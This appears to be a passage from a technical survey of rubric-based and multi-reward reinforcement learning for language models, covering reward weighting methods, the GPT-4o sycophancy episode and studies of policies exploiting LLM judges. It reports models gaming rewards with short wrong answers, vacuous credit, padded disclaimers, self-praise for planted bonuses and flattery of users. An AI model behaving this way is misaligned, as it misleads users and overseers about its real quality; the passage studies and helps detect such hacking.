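3. When η is small, e^(ηr(y)) is about 1 + ηr(y), and the rescaling divides by about 1 + ηr̄, where r̄ is the average reward. The new probability is therefore about p(y) × (1 + η(r(y) − r̄)). Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and the others become less likely.
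4. The average score on criterion m is the sum of p(y)sₘ(y) over all answers. The new probabilities change it by η times the average of sₘ(y)(r(y) − r̄).
5. That average is the covariance of sₘ and r. Averaging over prompts gives the law, with an error of order η².

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that gives only two answers to a prompt. One answer is true but long and badly formatted, and the other is false but short and neat. With equal weights on truth, conciseness and format, the true answer earns a reward of 1/3 and the false one earns 2/3. If the policy gives each answer half the time, the covariance of truth with the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1/3), or about −0.083, so training makes the policy less truthful.

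Once the policy gives the false answer 99% of the time, the covariance is only −0.003, because the policy's answers hardly vary. The rubric still scores the false answer higher by the same amount as before. A covariance near zero can therefore mean that a criterion has settled at a very low score, so developers should also check the score.

### How copying one criterion reverses another

Suppose a developer standardizes the scores for truthfulness, honesty and conciseness, so that each has a variance of 1 and the covariances equal the correlations. Truthfulness and honesty correlate at +0.6, truthfulness and conciseness at −0.5, and honesty and conciseness at −0.3. With equal weights, the covariance between conciseness and the reward is (1 − 0.5 − 0.3)/3, or +0.067, by the earlier formula for a weighted sum, so conciseness improves slowly.

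If someone then adds a reworded honesty criterion that always gets the same score as the original, the figure for conciseness becomes (1 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4, or −0.025, and conciseness declines.

| Criterion | Covariance with the reward, three criteria | With honesty copied |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | +0.367 | +0.425 |
| Honesty | +0.433 | +0.575 |
| Conciseness | +0.067 | −0.025 |

If the other criteria each have a weight of 1, conciseness improves only if its weight is above 0.8 under the original rubric, or above 1.1 once honesty counts twice. On a single prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of these effects but not their direction.

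The law applies to one small step, and the correlations can change after it. For example, if this policy learned to give short true answers, truthfulness and conciseness would become less opposed. The idealised step also adjusts the answers to each prompt independently, whereas a real update changes parameters that affect the answers to every prompt.

### Nine methods on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

Lu and Jiang tested whether a better way of combining objectives avoids the problem. They compared nine existing methods, five that combine the rewards and four that combine the separate gradients (the directions in which each objective would move the model's parameters). In their main test, they trained three small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, which programs scored. They counted a run as showing interference if the score on one objective fell well below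 its peak while the score on another improved.

They ran ten methods on each model, including their own, COVER. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Of those 19 runs, 18 used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. All 30 runs used an algorithm without GRPO's limit on the size of updates, but repeating them with GRPO still produced interference in 21, all but one on Qwen2.5.

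Training on each objective alone shows how much of the loss comes from combining them. These are the final results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base:

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy training alone brought most of the gain in clarity, so those two objectives hardly conflict. The pressure to be short did the damage, and the scoring rule made that pressure unusually strong. The rule counts an answer as concise if it is shorter than the average of all the answers so far in training. That average falls as the answers get shorter, so the model is always pushed to write less. In other experiments with the same rule, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and passed fewer tests, and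 news summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. A fixed length limit for each prompt would probably do less harm.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, and only the equally weighted sum showed interference. Results for larger models were similarly mixed. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. Accuracy fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 for Ministral-8B.

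Lu and Jiang's theoretical explanation is that training can stall at a poor compromise if the model gives the best answer too little probability, or if the updates from different tokens cancel out. They can't test this directly because calculating the quantities involved takes too much computation for a language model. In practice, a developer can't assume weights that worked on one model will work on another.

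The covariances predicted some of the declines. In an instruction-following test, the "helpfulness" objective covaried negatively with the reward on 42% of prompts, and it fell by 0.04 while instruction following rose by 0.19. Helpfulness here was only a word count, capped at 150 words, so it conflicted with conciseness by design. But mathematics accuracy and the programs' pass rate also fell from their peaks, although their covariances were negative on almost no prompts. A positive covariance is therefore only weak evidence that an objective won't decline over a long training run.

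### Raising the weight of a lagging criterion

COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting) uses the law to adjust the criteria's weights during training. It keeps a running average of each criterion's covariance with the advantages that drive the update. If the average is below a target, COVER raises the criterion's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, although a criterion's share of the total weight falls when other weights rise.

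Lu and Jiang raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base from 0.358 to 0.435 with the highest covariance target they tried for accuracy. The drop from peak accuracy shrank from 0.149 to 0.101, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Because the covariance never reached this target, COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, and it ended at 74% of the total. A simple schedule that did the same might have worked as well. With targets inside the covariance's usual range, COVER was no better than equal weights.

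COVER works best on gradual declines. It reduced the drop in the programs' pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but it didn't stop the news summaries from collapsing, because most of that damage happened before the weights had changed much. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only one of the four targets reliably reduced the drop in accuracy and also ended above equal weights.

### Scaling each criterion separately

COVER changes the weights but still adds the scores before GRPO calculates the advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order discards information. Suppose a group has two answers and the rubric has two yes-or-no criteria. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the better answer meets both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same.

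Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) changes the order:

1. Subtract the group mean from each criterion's scores and divide by that criterion's own standard deviation. Each answer now has a separate advantage for every criterion.
2. Multiply these advantages by the criterion weights and add them up.
3. Standardize the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that a longer rubric doesn't produce larger updates.

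Before GDPO's last step, the answer that meets both criteria gets +2 and the answer that meets only one gets +1. That step can also change the size of the updates. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that if there is only one criterion and its scores differ within only a quarter of the groups, GDPO's advantages are twice as large as GRPO's.

GDPO helps most when the scores have different spreads. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, scoring correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format.

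Scaling the criteria separately doesn't remove duplicates. In the Suez group, exactly one answer fails each criterion, so all three criteria have the same spread. GDPO therefore leaves the relative advantages unchanged, and truthfulness and honesty still count as two criteria.

GDPO also can't separate every tie. If two answers meet only one criterion and a third meets only the other, the two criteria have opposite scores and the same spread, so with equal weights their advantages cancel. Liu and colleagues describe this case but write that GDPO would give the answers non-zero advantages.

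Dividing by each criterion's spread also magnifies rare differences. If only one answer in 16 meets a criterion, its advantage on that criterion is +3.87. If half of the answers meet it, each of them gets +1. The rare pass may be a judge's mistake. Programs calculated all the rewards in the GDPO experiments, so the results don't show how well GDPO works with a noisy judge. Fan and colleagues found that equalizing criteria can make a model judge's rankings worse, which is a reason to test GDPO before using it with one.

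### Why an easy length reward wins

Liu and colleagues also trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B learned to meet the length limit within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO.

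Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on DeepSeek-R1-7B, changing the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

Part of the reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the length reward alone determines the advantages, and the division cancels its weight. This doesn't explain the result for GDPO, which applies the weights after scaling each reward. But any policy that can easily satisfy a reward will probably learn to do so eventually, and a smaller weight may only delay this.

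A gate worked better than a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues paid the length reward only if the answer was also correct. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

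Only gated GDPO raised accuracy above its starting level. With the gate, reducing the length weight also caused more answers to go over the limit, as expected.

The covariance law explains why the gate protects accuracy. Let c be the policy's chance of being correct on a prompt and b its chance of being both correct and short. The covariance between correctness and the gated length reward is b(1 − c), which is never negative. On the same prompt, the ungated length reward covaries negatively with correctness whenever short answers are more often wrong. Even with the gate, conciseness can covary negatively with the total reward, as the higher share of long answers suggests.

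### A rising reward with falling accuracy

A policy can exploit the way a rubric adds up its scores even if every score is accurate. For example, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

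The policy had learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points. As these answers became more common, fewer groups contained a correct answer, so training had fewer chances to reinforce correct answers.

Giving accuracy twice the weight of each of the other two rewards raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 37.5% with equal weights to 45.9%, still below the untrained model's 55.9%. With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, a short, well-formatted wrong answer still earns 1.5, the same as a correct answer that fails on the other two criteria.

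Yuan and colleagues' method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. Each reward's weight is proportional to the product of three factors. The first is larger if the reward's average is below the others', the second if its scores vary a lot, and the third if it has stopped improving. The table shows average accuracy with three training algorithms.

| Algorithm | Equal weights | AMRP |
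|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 60.7% |
| GDPO | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Proximal policy optimization | 54.3% | 57.8% |

With GRPO, AMRP lowered the format score from 94.4 to 70.2 and the length score from 94.2 to 69.3. If all three rewards mattered equally, the model trained with equal weights would be better. The adaptive weights help here because accuracy, which the developers care about most, is also the hardest to improve. If a minor criterion lagged behind, the same rule would shift weight towards it.

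AMRP made much less difference when the rewards overlapped. Yuan and colleagues trained the same model on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, using scores from a learned reward model. The average score was 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with AMRP. Most of the danger seems to come from criteria that are opposed or very unequal in difficulty.

### Criteria the policy can learn from now

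A low score on a criterion doesn't show whether the policy can improve on it yet. If every answer in a group fails the criterion, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and a larger weight makes no difference. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a criterion's importance from its current usefulness for training. Its method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation but gives more weight in training to criteria on which the policy's current answers score differently.

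Tyagi and colleagues at Scale AI trained three models on two datasets, one with only text and one with text and images. POW3R beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. It raised both the average rubric reward and the share of prompts whose answer met every required criterion.

Other groups found smaller gains when they used POW3R as a baseline for their own methods. Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 61.1% for POW3R on seven medical and scientific benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for ordinary rubric training. Yazdani and colleagues measured a gain of 0.9 points. The saving in training steps may be the stronger reason to use POW3R.

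POW3R and GDPO adjust the criteria in nearly opposite ways. POW3R favours criteria whose scores vary within a group, and scores on a yes-or-no criterion vary most when half the answers meet it. GDPO divides by the standard deviation, which raises the influence of criteria that almost all or almost none of the answers meet. Both papers report better results than GRPO, but on different tasks and with different kinds of reward. An unreliable judge is a problem for POW3R because random errors also make a criterion appear to distinguish between answers.

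### One group of criteria at a time

A developer can train on one quality at a time instead of choosing weights. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) sorts HealthBench criteria into groups for completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training uses only one group, and the stages repeat in a fixed order. Qwen3-32B was the judge in both training and the final test.

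| Policy | All criteria together | One group at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Each training step also took about half as long, probably because the judge had fewer criteria to grade. The score gains are consistent but small, and they come from one dataset and one judge.

Lan attributes them to variance. An average of several imperfectly correlated scores varies less than the scores themselves. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the variance within a group of answers was 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the five separate groups of criteria. Lan argues that this makes the combined reward a weaker signal. But the GRPO formula in the paper divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself produce smaller advantages.

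For small steps, the covariance law predicts almost no difference between the two methods. In the earlier example with three criteria, a step on truthfulness changes conciseness in proportion to −0.5, a step on honesty by −0.3 and a step on conciseness by +1. The total is +0.2, the same as three steps on the equally weighted average, so taking turns doesn't remove a conflict between criteria. The gains more likely come from the long stages, during which the policy changes a lot, or from GRPO scaling each group of criteria separately, much as GDPO does.

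The order of the stages also matters. Lan tried a search that briefly trains on every group, then trains in full on the one that gives the best result. With trials on 30% of the data, the Qwen3-4B policy scored 0.746, compared with an average of 0.712 for five random orders. The search could skip groups but used each of the five exactly three times in 15 stages, so the improvement came from the order alone. The trials made training about 30% longer.

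Long stages are risky when criteria are opposed. While the policy trains on completeness, for example, nothing in the reward limits the length of its answers. Developers who use this method should measure every criterion at the end of each stage, including the ones not trained in that stage.

### When the overall advantage contradicts a criterion

All of these methods still give every token in an answer the same advantage. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that advantage contradicts an individual criterion. It uses the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so an answer's advantage is exactly the sum of one credit per criterion. Each credit is the criterion's share of the total weight times the difference between the answer's score on that criterion and the group average.

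In the Suez group, the long true answer has credits of +0.083 for truthfulness, +0.083 for honesty and −0.25 for conciseness. These add up to an overall advantage of −0.083, so the truthfulness and honesty credits have the opposite sign to the overall advantage.

At least one credit had the opposite sign to the overall advantage in 54.6% of answers in medicine and 50.4% in science. These rates don't necessarily indicate a serious problem, since a rubric with seven or more criteria will often include one small credit whose sign is opposite to the rest. But standard rubric training did make answers worse on some criteria. In medicine, Qwen3-8B learned to meet 36.7% of the criteria it had failed before training but began to fail 10.8% of those it had met, a loss that an average score hides.

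CoCA, short for criterion-aware credit assignment, directs each credit to the tokens that earned it:

1. Calculate the credits, and select the two largest for each answer, ignoring their signs.
2. Show the policy one of these criteria along with the question, and run it over its own answer again. At each token, measure how much the criterion changes the policy's probabilities for what comes next.
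3. Give more of that criterion's credit to the tokens where the probabilities changed most, keeping the average credit per token the same.
4. Add the credits for all the criteria at each token, and use the sums as the advantages.

In the Suez answer, the sentence with the year could then keep a positive advantage while the padding gets a negative one.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, CoCA raised Qwen3-8B's average on the seven benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.5%. In medicine, the share of failed criteria that the policy learned to meet rose to 46.3%, and the share of met criteria that it began to fail dropped to 8.6%. When Zhu and colleagues moved the same advantages to random tokens, the average fell to 53.1%, below the untrained model's 55.3%. This drop is good evidence that CoCA finds relevant tokens.

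CoCA is the most promising of these methods for criteria that depend on different parts of an answer, such as a correct dose and an unsupported claim elsewhere. It helps less when one criterion rewards the same words that another penalizes. If a caveat makes an answer more honest but less concise, the caveat's tokens receive positive credit from one criterion and negative credit from the other, and the weights still determine which is larger.

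### Correlated rewards and over-optimization

Two criteria whose scores rise together can also cause trouble if neither measures quality perfectly. Raising an imperfect score usually improves the answers at first, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied where that point lies when a policy trains on several rewards at once. They trained a small dialogue model, GPT-2, with one reward for overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent.

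They found that correlation between the rewards shifts the score at which each one stops being useful. A developer therefore can't train on each reward separately, note the score at which quality peaks, and use those scores as limits when training on the rewards together. The covariance law suggests that this happens because training on one reward also raises any other that covaries positively with it. The second reward may then pass its useful range even if its own weight is small.

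Moskovitz and colleagues instead set a target for each reward and adjust its weight during training to keep the score near that target. Once a reward reaches its useful limit, there is no incentive to raise it further. This especially suits conciseness, since few developers want answers to keep getting shorter. However, scores don't always stay near their targets. In Lu and Jiang's instruction-following test, a method of this type had a minimum of 0.85 for conciseness but ended at 0.58.

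### User feedback and sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), lists among the likely causes a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

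OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. User ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

The covariance law shows how this can happen without anyone removing a safeguard. Suppose, in an invented example, that a measure of candour has a covariance of +0.1 with the old reward and −0.3 with user ratings. If the developers add the ratings with a weight of 0.2, its covariance with the new total is +0.04, so candour still improves. With a weight of 0.5, the covariance is −0.05, so candour declines. OpenAI has not published the weights or correlations in its own training, so this is only a plausible explanation.

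OpenAI's standard evaluations and user trials looked positive before the release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. User ratings were a poor check because the new reward had trained the model to get high ratings.

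## How trained models exploit a rubric, and how to detect it

The reward used in training is a poor measure of whether the model has improved, because training pushes the policy towards whatever earns that reward. This was the problem with user ratings in the GPT-4o update, and it applies equally to a judge's scores on a rubric. The judge may give credit for something the answer doesn't contain, or it may grade every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. A stronger judge using the same rubric can expose the first failure, but exposing the second requires a judge that compares answers without the rubric.

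### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested for both failures. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts using the same rubrics and grading instructions, so any difference in score came from the judge.

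Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge passes at one checkpoint but failed at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 8, the rate is 40%.

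| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15% to 21% | stayed at 19% to 28% |

Larger policies did no better on this measure. Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising rate doesn't prove by itself that the policy is getting better at fooling the judge. A judge whose verdicts vary at random also produces new credits, and once real improvement slows, these mistakes make up a larger share of the total. The scores are stronger evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the same policy's score rose from 21.4% to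 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and still scored 31.6% at step 450.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits the panel rejected in its runs may therefore have been correct.

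### Where the judges went wrong

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 rejected credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three kinds. The criterion "Recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours" can illustrate all three.

- The judge accepts part of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). For example, the answer recommends 150 mEq but gives no period.
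- The judge treats something implied as if the answer stated it (34.6%). The answer advises a cautious partial correction, and the judge infers the dose.
- The judge accepts a related idea or the right general topic (29.4%). The answer explains how doctors calculate a bicarbonate dose but doesn't recommend one.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies apparently wrote more of the kind of text on which judges already make mistakes, rather than discovering an exotic trick, so an audit before training should find many of the weak points.

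Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, examine an extreme case they call vacuous credit, where the judge passes a criterion although nothing in the answer could meet it. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion is that the answer asks where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes the criterion.

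To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met a particular criterion but kept the generic statements. The other removed the generic statements but kept the required content. The table shows how many of the credits remained after each edit.

| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
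|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Both judges reacted only weakly to the missing content. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left traces of the content it was supposed to remove, the true figures in the first column would be lower, but probably still high.

One such mistake can reverse an update. Suppose four answers earn 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and one of the 2/3 rewards includes a vacuous credit worth 1/3. That answer has an advantage of +1. Without the mistake, its reward would be 1/3 and its advantage −0.58, so GRPO would make it less likely instead of more likely.

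Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of the two judges. In both runs, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. An audit by a stronger model found vacuous credit throughout. Each result comes from a single run.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own. Their system, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. The system records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when the bonus rises but the rubric score doesn't improve.

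The experiments covered four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed output format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges, and the prompts came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, all except blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench.

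Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues relate the starting step to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio below 1 means successful answers have the feature less often than unsuccessful ones.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
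|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The pattern fits the covariance law. If good answers tend to have a feature, training on real quality makes the feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. If good answers tend to lack the feature, training on quality and the bonus initially push in opposite directions. The order is nearly perfect, although there are only six runs.

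After exploitation began, most of the features spread quickly, except the format on VerInstruct. Qwen3-4B could produce that format only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The biases that need the closest watching are therefore those toward features that a policy can produce easily and that often accompany good answers, such as headings, disclaimers and a confident tone.

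Training on HealthBench prompts without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The damage didn't always show up on a general benchmark. The model that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored higher on Arena-Hard than the model trained without a bias (10.5 compared with 8.5), but its strict score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, was lower (23.7 compared with 33.3).

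### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B greatly reduced the first failure, but the answers still got worse in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the final policy from the GPT-OSS-120B medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they were not.

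The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges weren't neutral, because their instructions told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. A patient who wanted every possibility listed might choose differently. Still, the same pattern appeared with all three judges and, to some degree, in every run. Even in the mildest case, science with the strong judge, the judges without the rubric preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of prompts.

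The mix of criteria in the rubrics may explain this. Presence criteria require an answer to include something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while absence criteria require it to avoid something, such as a false claim or invented detail. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics, presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. This imbalance is natural, since it is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

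During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The policy also met fewer of the criteria that forbid something, down from 59.4% to 53.0%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

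Longer answers contained more false claims, but the individual claims don't seem to have become less reliable. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The judges' scale for factual correctness counts errors, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same error rate. Counting errors makes sense for a patient who may act on any one of them, but a developer should know whether the number of errors or the error rate has changed.

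Mahmoud and colleagues call this explanation correlational because they didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric. They also found smaller losses on HealthBench prompts (−0.24 overall and −1.38 for conciseness) and note that HealthBench gives absence criteria more weight (22.5%). But that weighting can't explain the smaller losses, because they tested the same policy, trained on the original rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings never saw HealthBench's criteria. The smaller losses more likely come from the different prompts.

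*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* confirms the reversal with other models and offers a different explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with Doubao-mini as the judge, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on the detailed criteria for each prompt rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which assess whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required it not to bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

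The paper blames the weighted sum, under which minor points make up for a missed decision. To test this, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time:

| Change | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 26.0 |
| Response limit halved | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only as a whole | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 |
| No training | 54.1 |

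Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly reduced the loss, so length alone isn't the cause. Changing only the aggregation recovered between 32% and 38% of the loss. The paper concludes that the medical criteria didn't cause the loss, but that conclusion is too strong because more than 60% of the loss remained. The lack of absence criteria could well account for part of the rest.

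### Runs in which answers became shorter

Training on a rubric does not always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch, who built the Autorubric framework, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts with detailed instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash judging the answers against expert criteria. By step 25, the average score on 81 validation prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the average answer had shrunk from 1,097 tokens to 733.

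This evidence is weaker than it looks. Step 25 was the best of ten checkpoints, and answer length had no clear trend over all 50 steps. In the training batches, the average answer shrank from 1,158 tokens in the first pass through the data to 782 in the third, then grew to 1,452 in the fifth. The validation score fell to 0.629 by step 45. The training score also fell, which suggests unstable training, since reward hacking would have raised it. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the original model and the step-25 policy, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

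Penalties for incorrect content may help keep answers short. Every criterion in the training rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues had a positive weight. *ConRub-Med* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It compares yes-or-no scoring with a three-level scale that subtracts credit for incorrect content. Yes-or-no scoring produced higher training rewards (0.780 to 0.802, compared with about 0.752) but a lower average on medical tests (49.26 compared with 51.51). The full method, which uses the three-level scale, gave the shortest answers of all the variants. Penalties don't fully prevent exploitation, because HealthBench's rubrics include them and Fan and Yoon still saw the reward and the panel's score diverge.

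The task matters too. Rao and Callison-Burch used prompts that specify format and style, so extra material adds little reward and may break an instruction. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares training on original queries with training on queries and rubrics designed together. With the original queries, answers grew from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, hedging language increased by 114%, and the share of "must not" criteria that the policy met fell by 30 percentage points. With the redesigned queries and rubrics, the policy improved on every kind of criterion. Its answers were much shorter but still grew from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters, a relative increase at least as large.

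A short training run doesn't explain the difference, because the damage can appear early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a repeat of the medical training lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end.

Falling answer length can also be a bad sign. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank the answers almost to nothing because the policy learned to skip its reasoning. When the researchers used their own reward without its length penalty, the answers grew without limit.

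### The self-internalization gap

Reference judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, captures how much the policy's writing changes when it is given the rubric.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions, and have it write ten answers to each test prompt.
2. For every token in those answers, calculate the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it with the rubric in view.
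3. Do the same for the same tokens with only the user's prompt in view.
4. Subtract the average in step 2 from the average in step 3.

The gap is normally negative. If the typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A gap of zero would mean the policy already writes as if it had been given the rubric.

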